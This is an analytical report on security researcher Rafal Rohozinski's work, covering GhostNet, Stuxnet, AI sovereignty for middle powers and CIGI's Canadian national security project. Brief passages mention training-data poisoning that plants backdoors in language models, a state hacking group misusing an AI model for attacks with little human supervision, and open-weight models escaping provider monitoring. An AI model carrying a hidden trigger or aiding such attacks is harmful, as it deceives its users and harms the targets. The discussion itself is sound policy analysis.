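# Rafal Rohozinski on artificial intelligence, national security and Canadian strategy

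## Who is Rafal Rohozinski, and what did his earlier work say about states and cyberspace?

Rafal Rohozinski is a Canadian security researcher and businessman. He co-founded the SecDev Group, an Ottawa firm that analyses digital and geopolitical risk for governments and companies, and from the early 2000s he helped run two research projects on what states do in cyberspace. More recently he has written and spoken about artificial intelligence and the choices it forces on middle powers, states such as Canada that have real diplomatic and economic weight but cannot set the terms of world politics alone. He is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, according to the World Bank's short biography *Rafal Rohozinski*, and he took part in CIGI's project on national security. He made his name with earlier work on hackers, criminals and governments.

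### Career and research projects

According to SecDev's own history, Rohozinski, Deirdre Collings and Robert Muggah founded the company in 2007. It grew out of a security programme at the University of Cambridge, where Rohozinski directed the Advanced Network Research Group. The name is short for "security and development", and all three founders had worked in conflict zones for the United Nations and other bodies. *Rafal Rohozinski*, a biography from the French technical university Cnam, says he did 17 years of field work in 37 countries before SecDev and held a fellowship at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London until February 2019. He has also held fellowships at the Munk School in Toronto and the Ford Foundation. Small Wars Journal's *Rafal Rohozinski* says he also took part in talks between Americans, Russians and Chinese on the military use of cyberspace. These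 were "track 1.5" talks, which bring together officials and outside experts.

The first of the two research projects, the OpenNet Initiative, ran from 2002 to 2014 as a partnership between Rohozinski's group, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Harvard's Berkman Center and the Oxford Internet Institute. The partners used software tools and a network of local investigators to test which websites governments blocked, eventually in 74 countries. MIT Press published the results in three volumes. Rohozinski and Ronald Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, also described "next generation" controls, which Eurozine's *Rafal Rohozinski* summarizes as a move from crude filtering to subtler mixtures of methods.

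Deibert and Rohozinski also founded the Information Warfare Monitor, which studied spying and attacks in cyberspace from 2003 until early 2012. SecDev supported the field investigations, and the Citizen Lab housed the laboratory analysis.

### The GhostNet investigation

Tibetan exile groups had complained since 2002 of malicious emails that led back to servers in China. In 2008 the Information Warfare Monitor's field investigator was collecting samples of these emails in India when a representative of the Dalai Lama asked for a security check of the Dalai Lama's office. The Monitor's *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) describes the investigation, which lasted ten months.

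The attackers' method did not require great skill. A target received an email that seemed to come from a familiar sender, in one case a Free Tibet campaign address, with a Word document attached. The document opened normally but also secretly installed a Trojan, a program that gives someone else control of the computer. Only 11 of 34 anti-virus products recognised the file as malicious.

On 10 September 2008 the investigators captured all the traffic going in and out of one of the 23 computers in the Dalai Lama's office. The computer had two families of malware, both disguising their traffic as ordinary web browsing. The investigators watched one of them send documents out of the office, including one on the negotiating position of the Dalai Lama's envoy in talks with China. The other led them to the network they named GhostNet. In further tests they found infections at the Tibetan government-in-exile,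 at Tibetan offices in London and New York, and at Drewla, a group that chats online with people inside China.

The laboratory phase began in December. Nart Villeneuve led the analysis at the Citizen Lab, starting from the captured traffic. The team looked up the addresses the infected machine had contacted, guessed file names on those servers, and found the attackers' unsecured control pages. They found 26 copies across four servers. Each listed infected computers by name and internet address, with the dates of first infection and latest contact. The machine from the Dalai Lama's office was on the list, so the laboratory findings matched those from the earlier phase of the investigation.

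The team then infected a decoy computer and used the attackers' page to make the decoy download gh0st RAT, a freely available remote-control program. Someone connected from a commercial internet account on Hainan, an island in southern China, and started sending commands to the decoy.

After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. They classed 397 of them, or 30.7 per cent, as high-value targets. (The report gives the share as 26.7 per cent, apparently a slip, and also as "close to 30%".) The average infection lasted 145 days. Some identifications were firm, such as Iran's foreign ministry and an unclassified computer at NATO's military headquarters. Others, including Bhutan's foreign ministry and 74 machines at the oil company PetroVietnam, rested only on the computer's name, which its owner can set to anything. The "high-value" label also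 covered machines that mattered to China's relations with Tibet, Taiwan or India, so the share of high-value targets is not independent proof of Chinese involvement.

The Information Warfare Monitor thought the evidence pointed most strongly to the Chinese state, but declined to accuse it. Its case for attribution (establishing who carried out a cyber operation and whether a state was behind it) was decent but circumstantial. The victims formed an arc around China's southern border. The attackers' connections led to Hainan, where the Chinese military has a signals intelligence base, and one server holding malicious files belonged to the provincial government.

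*Tracking GhostNet* gave several reasons for not attributing the operation to the Chinese government. An operator of gh0st RAT can route commands through a hijacked computer, so Hainan might have been only a relay. The malware spread through victims' contacts, and diplomats write to other diplomats, so the cluster of infected embassies could have been accidental. Criminals might have been collecting secrets to sell, patriotic hackers might have acted on their own, or another state might have staged the operation from Chinese territory. The researchers also had not seen what GhostNet's operators took, beyond system details and lists of file names, so they could not infer a motive from the stolen material.

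One story in the report more strongly suggests that the Chinese state was involved. Chinese intelligence officers reportedly held a young Drewla worker for two months and confronted her with transcripts of her online chats over several years. But the researchers heard this secondhand, and nothing in the story connects the transcripts to GhostNet. China denied involvement, and the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard says no conclusive link ever emerged.

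In 2009, Rohozinski and his co-authors wrote that they did not know who ran GhostNet and that it was probably not the first network of its kind. He has since been less careful. In *Rafal Rohozinski*, an undated first-person profile from the World Economic Forum, he credits the GhostNet report with documenting "the first state-sponsored cyber-espionage network". SecDev now describes GhostNet as Chinese espionage and the investigation as "SecDev-led", although the 2009 report credits a joint team. Neither the profile nor SecDev offers new evidence, so the 2009 report is the more reliable source.

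### Stuxnet and the uses of criminals

Two years later, Rohozinski turned from detecting attacks to examining what a state gains by launching one. He and James Farwell, a political consultant who had advised the US Department of Defense, wrote about Stuxnet, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) discovered in 2010. Its likely target was Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz.

*Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) explains how the Stuxnet worm worked. The target computers had no connection to the internet, so the worm had to reach them on devices such as USB sticks. It exploited four software flaws that nobody had yet patched, along with default passwords from Siemens, the maker of the industrial control software. It then searched for motor drives from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. Where it found them, it altered the frequency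 of the current so that the centrifuges switched between speeds they could not tolerate, and it hid the commands.

Farwell and Rohozinski called Stuxnet a "Frankenstein patchwork" of existing criminal code and technique, in some respects less stealthy than what criminals were already using, though much of the commentary treated it as a masterpiece. They argued more broadly that crime drives the development of cyber weapons and that states use the results. A state may borrow the code or use the criminals themselves as a proxy, meaning a criminal group, company or volunteer network that acts for a state and lets it deny involvement. Their examples were Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, where botnets (networks of hijacked computers) controlled by Russian criminals flooded national networks and government websites until they failed. In Georgia the attacks directly served a Russian military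 campaign. Russia denied any part in either case, and nobody could prove it was involved.

A weapon like Stuxnet appeals to governments partly because of its price. The authors guessed that Stuxnet cost less than a single fighter-bomber. It also helps a government hide its role, since a weapon made of common parts has no obvious maker. Air strikes on Iran risked civilian deaths, retaliation against American troops and a jump in oil prices. A worm might also reach a plant whose location the attacker doesn't know, which bombers cannot hit.

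Farwell and Rohozinski had reservations about Stuxnet, however. Security engineers analysed it within months, and Iran benefited from their work. About 40 per cent of the infections were outside Iran. Criminals who serve one government may sell the same service to another, and an adversary can copy a weapon once it is released. There was also little evidence of the damage when they wrote. The number of working centrifuges had fallen 23 per cent in the year to mid-2010, possibly because of Stuxnet.

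Their proposal on attribution bears most directly on policy. The law of armed conflict requires a victim to identify its attacker before striking back, and they thought the standard of proof was so demanding that states could use it to avoid responsibility. They wanted governments held responsible for attacks directed from networks under their jurisdiction, much as the United States after 2001 held countries responsible for harbouring terrorists. Under that rule, Russia would have been responsible for the attacks on Estonia regardless of who ordered them.

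This closes the gap that proxies exploit, but GhostNet raises a problem. If an attacker can hide behind a hijacked machine in Hainan, it can also hide behind one in Toronto, and Canada would be answerable for the attack. Farwell and Rohozinski accepted that retaliating against an innocent party would itself be aggression, but they did not settle how sure a victim has to be before retaliating.

Farwell and Rohozinski's account of Stuxnet's origins has aged badly. A later study, *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet*, describes the worm as a "quantum leap" in complexity and the centrepiece of a covert American campaign, Olympic Games, with technical links to the malware Duqu and Flame. The campaign, whose cover did not last, looks a lot like the dedicated state research programme they had considered unlikely.

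Part of the argument survives. A state programme can still borrow criminal code, and the attacks on Estonia and Georgia still show what hired botnets can do. But the suggestion that a government can get a Stuxnet cheaply from criminals is now weaker. Attackers can rent the means to flood a ministry's website, whereas wrecking centrifuges inside a guarded plant seems to have taken the resources of a great power, so a country planning its defences should not treat the two as the same threat.

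### Private networks and the problem of proof

Governments owned little of the infrastructure involved in these operations. GhostNet's operators used commercial internet accounts, one of their four control servers was at an American web-hosting company, and their victims included the accountants Deloitte & Touche in New York as well as foreign ministries. Stuxnet worked through Siemens software. Private parties also detected much of this activity. A university laboratory and a consultancy found GhostNet, while a Belarusian security firm found Stuxnet and the American company Symantec analyzed it. The Information Warfare Monitor complained that software makers had little incentive to put security first. A national plan that protects only the government's own systems therefore leaves out most of the places where attackers get in and most of the people likely to detect them.

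Proxies cause trouble later, when a government has to decide how to respond to an attack. Estonia sought help under NATO's collective-defence clause in 2007. The alliance declined to accuse Russia of an armed attack; the flood of traffic had injured nobody and done no permanent damage. Farwell and Rohozinski observed that how much support a victim can rally may depend on its power and importance.

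Canada has more influence than Estonia, but it too would need allies in a serious confrontation, and they would want to know who was responsible. The United States can act on its own intelligence if it must. Being able to prove attribution to others is therefore worth more to a middle power than to a superpower, although the two authors do not draw this conclusion. The GhostNet team thought such proof was possible. It noted that many earlier attacks on Tibetan groups were unsophisticated enough for an investigator with the right resources to trace them to particular places, and presumably to individuals. Attribution is weak partly because investigators lack resources, and a government can help fix that.

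### His interests

Rohozinski has a commercial stake in how governments answer these questions. SecDev says it has worked for the US Department of Defense, US Special Operations Command, the British Ministry of Defence, and Canada's foreign affairs and public safety ministries. In 2009 it set up an affiliate, now called Zeropoint Security, to sell the tools and techniques it had developed for finding espionage networks. The same year it began a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The GhostNet team used Palantir's software, and Palantir donated to the Monitor. In December 2024 CRDF Global (2024), a security-assistance organisation in Virginia, announced that it and SecDev would pursue cyber defence work together around the world.

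A firm like SecDev does better when governments take digital threats seriously, which is a reason to be warier of Rohozinski's unsupported threat estimates and of the firm's descriptions of its own record. The GhostNet figures are still worth using because the team took them from the attackers' own server lists and explained its method in detail.

Rohozinski's World Economic Forum profile also lists him as a board member of the Canadian Association of Defence and Security Industries (CADSI), which represents more than 1,000 companies. He no longer appears to hold the seat. CADSI's *Governance & Executive Leadership* and *Board of Directors* listed the same twelve directors in July 2026, and he was not among them. CADSI does not say when he left.

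## What does Rohozinski say AI changes for states, and what should Canada do?

Rohozinski's central claim is that whoever controls the best AI models has power over everyone who relies on them, including allies. He wants countries such as Canada to own more of the AI they use. *Who Controls the AI Future?* (Rohozinski, November 2025) describes a race between "digital feudalism" and AI sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to obtain, run and govern the AI it depends on without another state or a foreign company being able to cut it off.

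He made the case at length the following year in *Sovereignty by Download*, an article for CIGI. He mentions events of April 2026 and Canada's "recent AI strategy", so he probably finished the article after the government published that strategy in June.

Rohozinski has a stake in this debate, as he does in the one about cyber defence. The biography at the end of *Too Big to Secure*, an unsigned SecDev note from autumn 2025, lists him as co-chair of the Canadian AI Sovereignty and Innovation Cluster. He also leads SecDev's practice in geopolitical digital risk, and his CIGI article ends with questions for corporate boards about that kind of risk.

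### Competition between the United States and China

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their frontier models, the most capable at a given time. They keep the weights private; these are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, adapt it to a local language and run it on their own machines. Rohozinski considers this a bid for influence and calls it "soft power as a download".

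His opening example is Kimi K2.6, a free model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, which briefly led Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Another is AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers at McGill University in Montreal made by further training one of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on 20 African languages.

By Rohozinski's figures, the United States has more resources for AI than China. Private investment in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, and the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, compared with China's 15 per cent. The investment figures exclude state money, which matters more in China. The best American models are also some months ahead of the best open ones. But a ministry may prefer a slightly worse model that nobody can switch off, and he expects American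 pressure to make that preference more common. He argues that each time Washington tightens its export controls on chips, it strengthens the case for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

He considers cryptocurrency the cleanest evidence. People in South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia have adopted bitcoin and stablecoins (digital tokens whose issuers tie them to an ordinary currency), partly because sanctions and cautious Western banks shut them out of the dollar system. He sees the same shift under way in AI. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because most stablecoins track the dollar and the companies behind the largest ones can freeze a user's tokens. Adopting them therefore hardly frees people from American money or central control. Figures on how many governments run important services on Chinese models would test his claim much more directly, but he gives none.

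On security, SecDev also argues that if a few American providers serve much of the world, one flaw can hurt all their customers, whereas China's "AI in a box" keeps the damage local. It cites the security firm Veracode's finding that about 45 per cent of AI-generated code contains common vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's finding that roughly 250 poisoned training documents can give both small and large models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Both problems affect Chinese open models as much as American closed ones, so neither finding favours China's approach. An American provider can also repair its model once for all its customers, while each organisation running a downloaded copy has to replace it separately.

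A bigger difficulty is that China can withdraw its models too. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with them. Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025. Nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded, which is an advantage over renting. But a government that loses access to new versions is left with a model that will be out of date within a year or two.

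### Dependence among allies

Rohozinski thinks America's allies should worry about Washington as well as Beijing. European, Canadian, Japanese and Korean institutions increasingly use American models for analysis and decisions, which he calls the "cognitive layer" of the economy. American companies set the terms, subject to American export and sanctions law, and a president can change those terms at short notice. He says AI is the key strategic industry of this century, as energy was of the last, except that an AI supplier can change the terms remotely through software.

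He points to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. He adds that export controls aimed at China have disrupted allies' supply chains, and that since 2025 the US administration has treated access to frontier AI as a bargaining chip. These examples make a cut-off possible, but in none of them did Washington deny an ally an AI model.

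The nearest precedents come from other technologies. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* says President Trump forced Microsoft to suspend the email account of an International Criminal Court prosecutor who was investigating Israel. Microsoft has said it never stopped providing services to the court. The Ukrainian case is more alarming for a defence ministry because it happened during an operation, but a businessman made the decision, not a government.

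Cutting off allies would also hurt the United States. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, describes middle powers as increasingly important customers and suppliers. It also describes the American opportunity to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. An administration that accepted this analysis would try to keep allied customers. But Rohozinski's case doesn't depend on a cut-off being likely, because the threat of one can be enough to win a concession in a trade negotiation.

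Rohozinski borrows a comparison from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which began a partnership with SecDev in 2009. Karp argues that statecraft now revolves around AI as it once did around the atom. Rohozinski calls him "largely correct about the direction of travel" and adds that access to AI, like access to nuclear technology, is coming to separate great powers from everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the first half of his article, because Moonshot releases Kimi for free and enriched uranium is not available that way. The comparison works much better for advanced chips, which are scarce and hard to copy.

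### Intelligence work

Rohozinski expects AI to be most useful for making sense of events. In an undated newsletter, SecDev credits him with a CIGI article on "OSAINT", or open source AI intelligence analysis, and predicts that the new field will change how governments and businesses understand risk. ("Open source" here means publicly available information, not open models.) In his 2026 article, he says frontier models can take in news, sanctions filings, satellite images and financial data on a scale no human team can match, and find patterns across fields that a specialist would miss.

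Scholars of intelligence are less convinced that this is new. Agencies have always collected and sifted large amounts of information, and Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi, in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, see the growth of open-source work as an evolution of that practice. Canada's obstacles are also more legal and institutional than technical, and better AI models would not change the law. Open Canada describes the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) as tightly bound by privacy law and institutional limits. It cites a 2023 report, now old by the standards of AI, in which University of British Columbia researchers found that CSIS rarely used AI in its open-source collection.

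Rohozinski also argues that an institution should control the model it uses to think. He says a government outside the United States gives up part of its statecraft if it asks an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions. He applies the same rule to a company outside China that uses a Chinese model to judge its supply chain.

This danger differs from being cut off, because a skewed model keeps running. Downloading the model doesn't remove the skew, since a copy of Kimi in Ottawa has had the same training as a copy in Beijing. By this standard, the Chinese models he presents as an alternative to American dependence are also unsafe for sensitive work. A country would have to train its own models, or be able to test and retrain foreign ones very thoroughly. He gives no example of a model that slanted an analysis in its home country's favour, so the size of the danger is unclear.

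He also discusses training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of other models lose rare cases first, and those are what an analyst most needs in a crisis. This is a good reason to care where data comes from, but a weaker reason to want a national model, because a Canadian developer collecting text from the same internet would have the same problem.

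Ownership doesn't guarantee good analysis either. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials have reportedly blamed outdated intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the officials are right, a system entirely under American control still failed because people gave it outdated information.

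### War and cyber conflict

In these texts, Rohozinski says little about AI in war itself. He expects a series of shocks that arrive faster than governments can respond, including AI-enabled disinformation before elections and attacks on industrial equipment. He makes no claims about autonomous weapons, AI in targeting, or whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

Rohozinski's earlier work on Stuxnet suggests a position on AI, though this is an inference. He and Farwell thought states could assemble cyber weapons cheaply. Stuxnet's actual history counted against that view, but AI may make such weapons cheaper. Stuxnet relied on unpatched flaws, which are now easier to find. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser on its own. It also says a Chinese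 state-sponsored group used Anthropic's technology in 2025 to attack roughly 30 Western targets, including government bodies, with minimal human supervision.

That falls well short of a cheap Stuxnet. The worm's builders also needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way into it, and a list of browser flaws helps with neither. Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because AI is good at detection but poor at deception, which Stuxnet depended on. Defenders can also use a model like Mythos to find flaws and patch them first, though they have to patch every machine and an attacker needs only one they missed.

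Open-weight models could also make attribution harder. Anthropic was able to disrupt the Chinese group because the group was using Anthropic's own service. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen their activity. Running a model without a provider therefore protects attackers from being watched as well as middle powers from being cut off. Rohozinski doesn't discuss this trade-off when he writes about open models, which is surprising given that he spent years tracing hackers through their servers.

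### What he asks of Canada

Rohozinski calls Canada "the cautionary case". By his figures, it has about 10 per cent of the world's top AI researchers but attracts under 2 per cent of global venture capital for AI and ranks about 23rd for AI infrastructure. He says that without an industrial policy, the talent is just "an export pipeline". Research Money supports part of this diagnosis, reporting that Canada has the least publicly available compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) in the G7, and that most Canadian businesses rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for their compute.

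Rohozinski's comparison of Canadian and French commitments is misleading. He says the $2 billion over five years that Canada's 2024 budget committed to sovereign compute is about 2 per cent of what France committed in one weekend in February 2025. But France's €109 billion was pledged largely by private and foreign investors, including the Canadian firm Brookfield, while Canada's $2 billion was public money. His percentage also treats a Canadian dollar as worth a euro. The venture capital figure is also less damning than it looks, because Canada's economy is only about 2 per cent of the world's.

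His advice is vaguer than his diagnosis. He admires Switzerland, which in September 2025 released Apertus, a fully open model trained on a national supercomputer, and he mentions programmes in India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. "Hosting is not owning," he writes. "Renting is not building." He puts the rest of his advice as questions for any government, asking whether its industrial policy aims to own capability or rent it, whether its procurement rules can attract patient investors, and whether its security, economic and foreign-policy officials decide together. Presumably he wants Canada to pay for domestic models, support them through government purchasing and bring those officials into one forum. He proposes no budget and doesn't say whether Canada should train models from scratch or adapt foreign ones, or what it should do about chips, which it would still have to import.

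Others who study middle powers share his worry about dependence but mostly do not go as far as recommending ownership. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence exposes a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere, yet concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not try to be self-sufficient. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies but accepts that complete independence "remains unreachable". It calls foreign open models "significantly better" than foreign closed ones, though they could still create dependence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) advises Britain, Japan and European countries to back open-source AI instead of building their own ChatGPT.

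*Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) reports the views of technology and policy experts who think the country can deal with the risks without owning all the technology. They noted that France and Germany use American cloud services and AI models under local rules that protect their data. Rohozinski's point about the CLOUD Act is a partial answer, because a local rule does not stop an American court from giving orders to an American company, or a president from ordering the company to withdraw its service. But ownership has limits too. A Canadian data centre full of American-designed chips, for instance, still depends on American export rules when it needs new chips.

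How much of its AI Canada should own depends on which interruptions it could tolerate. A tax office can cope with a week of disruption while it changes supplier, and for most public services a downloaded model, some domestic compute and a second provider would be enough. Military intelligence may need models that Canadians have trained or at least thoroughly tested. Rohozinski's preference for smaller, "good enough" models fits this selective approach, which is cheaper and more defensible than following his slogans about ownership.

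Rohozinski thinks governments have a decade at most to choose deliberately, and less if quantum computers soon break the encryption that protects bitcoin and much internet traffic. The quantum threat is a reason for Canada to replace its encryption quickly, but it has little bearing on whether Canada should train its own AI models. The American standards agency published replacement encryption algorithms in 2024.

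In these texts, Rohozinski does not call for a new national security strategy, a public statement of the threats a government faces and how it will meet them. He does not propose a rule for responding to AI-enabled attacks, though he and Farwell once proposed one for cyberattacks. He also does not discuss people losing control of an AI system, a risk SecDev has listed as "AI breakout" alongside nuclear catastrophe and climate chaos.

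## What did CIGI's national security project say about technology threats, and what was his part in it?

In autumn 2020, CIGI, where Rohozinski is a fellow, began "Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy", a large project that argued for a new strategy. The pandemic had by then shown the need to plan for threats beyond espionage and military attack.

### The project and its main recommendations

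CIGI divided national security into ten themes and set up a working group for each. More than 250 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. Senior federal officials commented on the discussions and drafts, and other advisers looked at questions such as gender and human rights. The project's directors, Aaron Shull and Wesley Wark, chose theme leaders to write the ten reports.

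The theme leaders wrote independently and did not need their groups' agreement. CIGI's *Prepared*, the report on intelligence, draws on its working group's discussions and adds ideas about how the system could work better. The 250 experts were consulted but did not necessarily endorse the reports. The reports also do not represent government policy, although officials were involved.

In December 2021, the project's directors published their own report, *Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy* (Shull and Wark, 2021). They called for a national security review that would end in a published strategy describing current and expected threats, setting objectives, and offering options for stronger central leadership. The threats they listed included the effects of climate change, damage to economic security and what CIGI calls "uncontrolled technological change".

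A memo to the prime minister gives the fullest account of what they wanted. The Privy Council Office's *Correspondence from the Centre for International Governance Innovation* (2024) became public through the inquiry into foreign interference, though officials wrote it in 2022. (The Privy Council Office is the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.) According to the memo, Shull and Wark proposed:

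- a cabinet committee on national security, with the prime minister in the chair
- a National Security Council to bring information together for senior decision-makers
- a coordinating role, set out in law, for the prime minister's National Security and Intelligence Advisor
- a review of the country's security capabilities and laws, including an update to the act that governs CSIS, the intelligence service
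- more sharing of intelligence.

They also proposed redefining national security as protection from major threats to Canada's democratic institutions, economy, social fabric, values and interests. This would include a pandemic or a hostile takeover of a technology company, which an older definition might miss. But almost any serious national problem would qualify, so the definition does little to help a minister choose between threats.

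The update to the CSIS act matters most for AI, because the service's difficulties with AI are largely legal. CSIS wanted the change too.

Officials thought several of the recommendations deserved further study, partly because a University of Ottawa task force had made similar ones in May 2022. The memo treats the two reports as independent signs of a consensus, but neither was very independent of official opinion. Serving officials had advised CIGI's authors, former security chiefs sat on the Ottawa task force, and the Privy Council Office observed that CIGI's ideas reflected discussions already under way among security agencies. One of the proposals would also have strengthened the position of Jody Thomas, who signed the memo as National Security and Intelligence Advisor. She asked the prime minister only to sign a polite reply.

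### Rohozinski's role

Rohozinski's part in the project is unconfirmed. He did not write the technology report, and its acknowledgements do not name him, though they list only participants who agreed to be named. He may have led another theme, joined a working group, advised the directors or had no formal role. His CIGI fellowship does not show whether he took part, because fellows do many kinds of work.

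Rohozinski spoke about closely related matters at another CIGI event, a panel for public servants with Maithili Mavinkurve, who co-wrote the technology report. The Canada School of Public Service published the recording in *The New Economy Series* in February 2022. But he mentions an American indictment of Russian intelligence officers in the previous 24 hours, which dates his talk to October 2020, around the time the project began.

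He argued that engineers built the internet to keep working, with little thought for security, and that societies now depend on it too heavily to prevent every failure. He therefore wanted governments to aim for "digital resilience", the ability to keep services going through a crisis and recover afterwards. This would require cybersecurity, plans for operating during a breach, and rules on data and privacy that people trust. He also wanted heavy investment in digital skills.

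One of his examples was NotPetya, malicious code that Russian intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017 and that also crippled the shipping company Maersk. He said the code came from the US National Security Agency, which is partly right. NotPetya spread with the help of a stolen NSA tool, but its Russian operators built much of the rest. In 2011, he and Farwell had described the dangers of states borrowing from criminals. NotPetya adds the danger of a state using a weapon that another state has lost.

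His model of resilience was South Korea, which had repurposed traffic cameras and other sensors for public health and enforced quarantines with GPS. He did not discuss how this fits with his call for strong privacy rules, an odd omission for someone who had spent a decade documenting how governments control the internet.

In 2020, Rohozinski was less critical of Canada than he is now. He said the country had mostly got cybersecurity right, citing its national strategy and its new Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (whose head was moderating the panel). But he already expected the most important new uses of AI to come from Asia's big cities, with Canadians "at best" participants and consumers. His remedy then was resilience and skills, and he did not propose owning AI models until later.

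### Emerging and disruptive technologies

The project covers AI mainly in its ninth thematic report, *Emerging Technologies, Game Changers and the Impact on National Security* (Araya and Mavinkurve 2022), which examines what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). Daniel Araya is a consultant on AI and technology policy. Mavinkurve is an engineer and co-founder of Sightline Innovation, a Canadian company that makes software for sharing and controlling data.

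They define an EDT as a technology that is radically new, grows rapidly, has wide effects and remains somewhat ambiguous. They take five areas from NATO's then secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg: AI, quantum technologies, data security, computing hardware, and biological and synthetic materials. Their own longer list includes battery storage and space technology. A category this wide is useful for deciding what to watch, but it groups together very different threats, such as better batteries and engineered viruses.

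Araya and Mavinkurve give a good reason for treating these technologies differently from older weapons. Governments developed the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft and could keep them secret for a while. AI spreads because companies do most of the work on it, researchers cooperate across borders, and prices fall. They conclude that no country will have a monopoly on military AI. Rohozinski's later comparison of AI with nuclear technology suggests otherwise.

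Some of their examples are overstated. They say small groups with little more than personal computers can launch devastating attacks on critical infrastructure, but Stuxnet's history suggests otherwise. They also cite the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan as an example of what a swarm of cheap autonomous drones can do. Azerbaijan's success owed much to Turkish drones flown by pilots on the ground and to Israeli munitions that circle before striking. The war showed that drones could destroy expensive armour and air defences, but was a poor test of autonomy.

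### Data as the basis of national security

Araya and Mavinkurve mainly argue that data has become the basis of national security. They say developers need data to train AI, which runs weapons, power grids and financial systems, so whoever holds the data gains economic and military power. They want Canada to treat data as a national asset, comparable to its natural resources.

Like Rohozinski, Araya and Mavinkurve worry about the CLOUD Act, and they point out that American companies can hand over Canadians' data under it without anyone telling Ottawa. Internet traffic between two Canadian cities often passes through American servers. Canada could also lose access to data or services it relies on, even without any hostility. The two imagine an ally under cyberattack closing its digital borders to protect itself and cutting Canada off. This scenario is a useful addition to Rohozinski's arguments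 about dependence, which concentrate on pressure from Washington.

Moving data to Canada would protect Canadians if an ally shut its borders, provided the service could run without help from abroad, but the data would still be within reach of American law. Araya and Mavinkurve quote a 2018 white paper in which the Canadian government accepted that Canada lacks full sovereignty over its data as long as its cloud provider is subject to foreign law.

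Their economic case is weaker. They note that intangible assets grew from 16 per cent of the S&P 500 in 1976 to nearly 90 per cent, but that figure includes patents, brands and much else, so it is weak evidence of the value of data. They also point to 23andMe, an American company worth $3.2 billion that had collected genetic data from many Canadians. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it for $305 million. The data had not been a reliable source of wealth, but it was still a security problem, because hackers had stolen information on almost 7 million customers in 2023 and the rest went to a new owner through an American court.

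The report's discussion of AI is also dated. Its latest references are from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Araya and Mavinkurve mention competition over chips but propose nothing about it, and they discuss computing power mainly in a footnote on data infrastructure. They do not consider the problem that now occupies Rohozinski, which is that a country might keep all its data at home and still depend on a foreign company's model to use it.

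### A sovereign cloud and a stronger technology chief

Araya and Mavinkurve make 13 proposals, without costs or an order of priority. The most ambitious is a sovereign Canadian cloud backed by satellite internet. They suggest supporting the Canadian company Telesat for the satellite internet. They present the cloud as an alternative to foreign providers for sensitive data and say it need not force everyone to store data in Canada. Elsewhere they go further and call for requiring certain critical industries to store, route and process sensitive data inside the country. They leave open whether the government should help create Canadian rivals to Amazon and Microsoft or write rules that let smaller firms compete.

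A national data infrastructure would sit alongside the cloud. Federal and provincial governments would agree on standards so that hospitals, for example, could exchange records securely. The pandemic had shown how badly provinces shared health data. The authors cite Estonia as one model, though they admit that a unitary state of 1.3 million people is an imperfect guide for a federation. Another is Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data under common rules. Gaia-X let in the big American cloud companies, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021, which suggests it is hard to build an alternative to companies that are also members.

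Araya and Mavinkurve also recommend "data trusts", bodies that manage shared data under agreed rules. Mavinkurve's company makes a data trust platform, as her biography in the report says. The idea may still be a good one, but evidence from someone with less to gain would be more convincing. Their enthusiasm for blockchain also calls for caution. They say it records transactions "without error", but a blockchain also preserves any false entries made in it.

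Their proposal for the government's chief technology officer is more practical. This official would oversee how departments choose, buy and use technology, and work with security officials on the risks. A single office could notice when several departments depend on the same foreign supplier, which no department would see alone. The authors do not say whether the officer could overrule a minister's department. Without that power, the officer might only be able to give advice.

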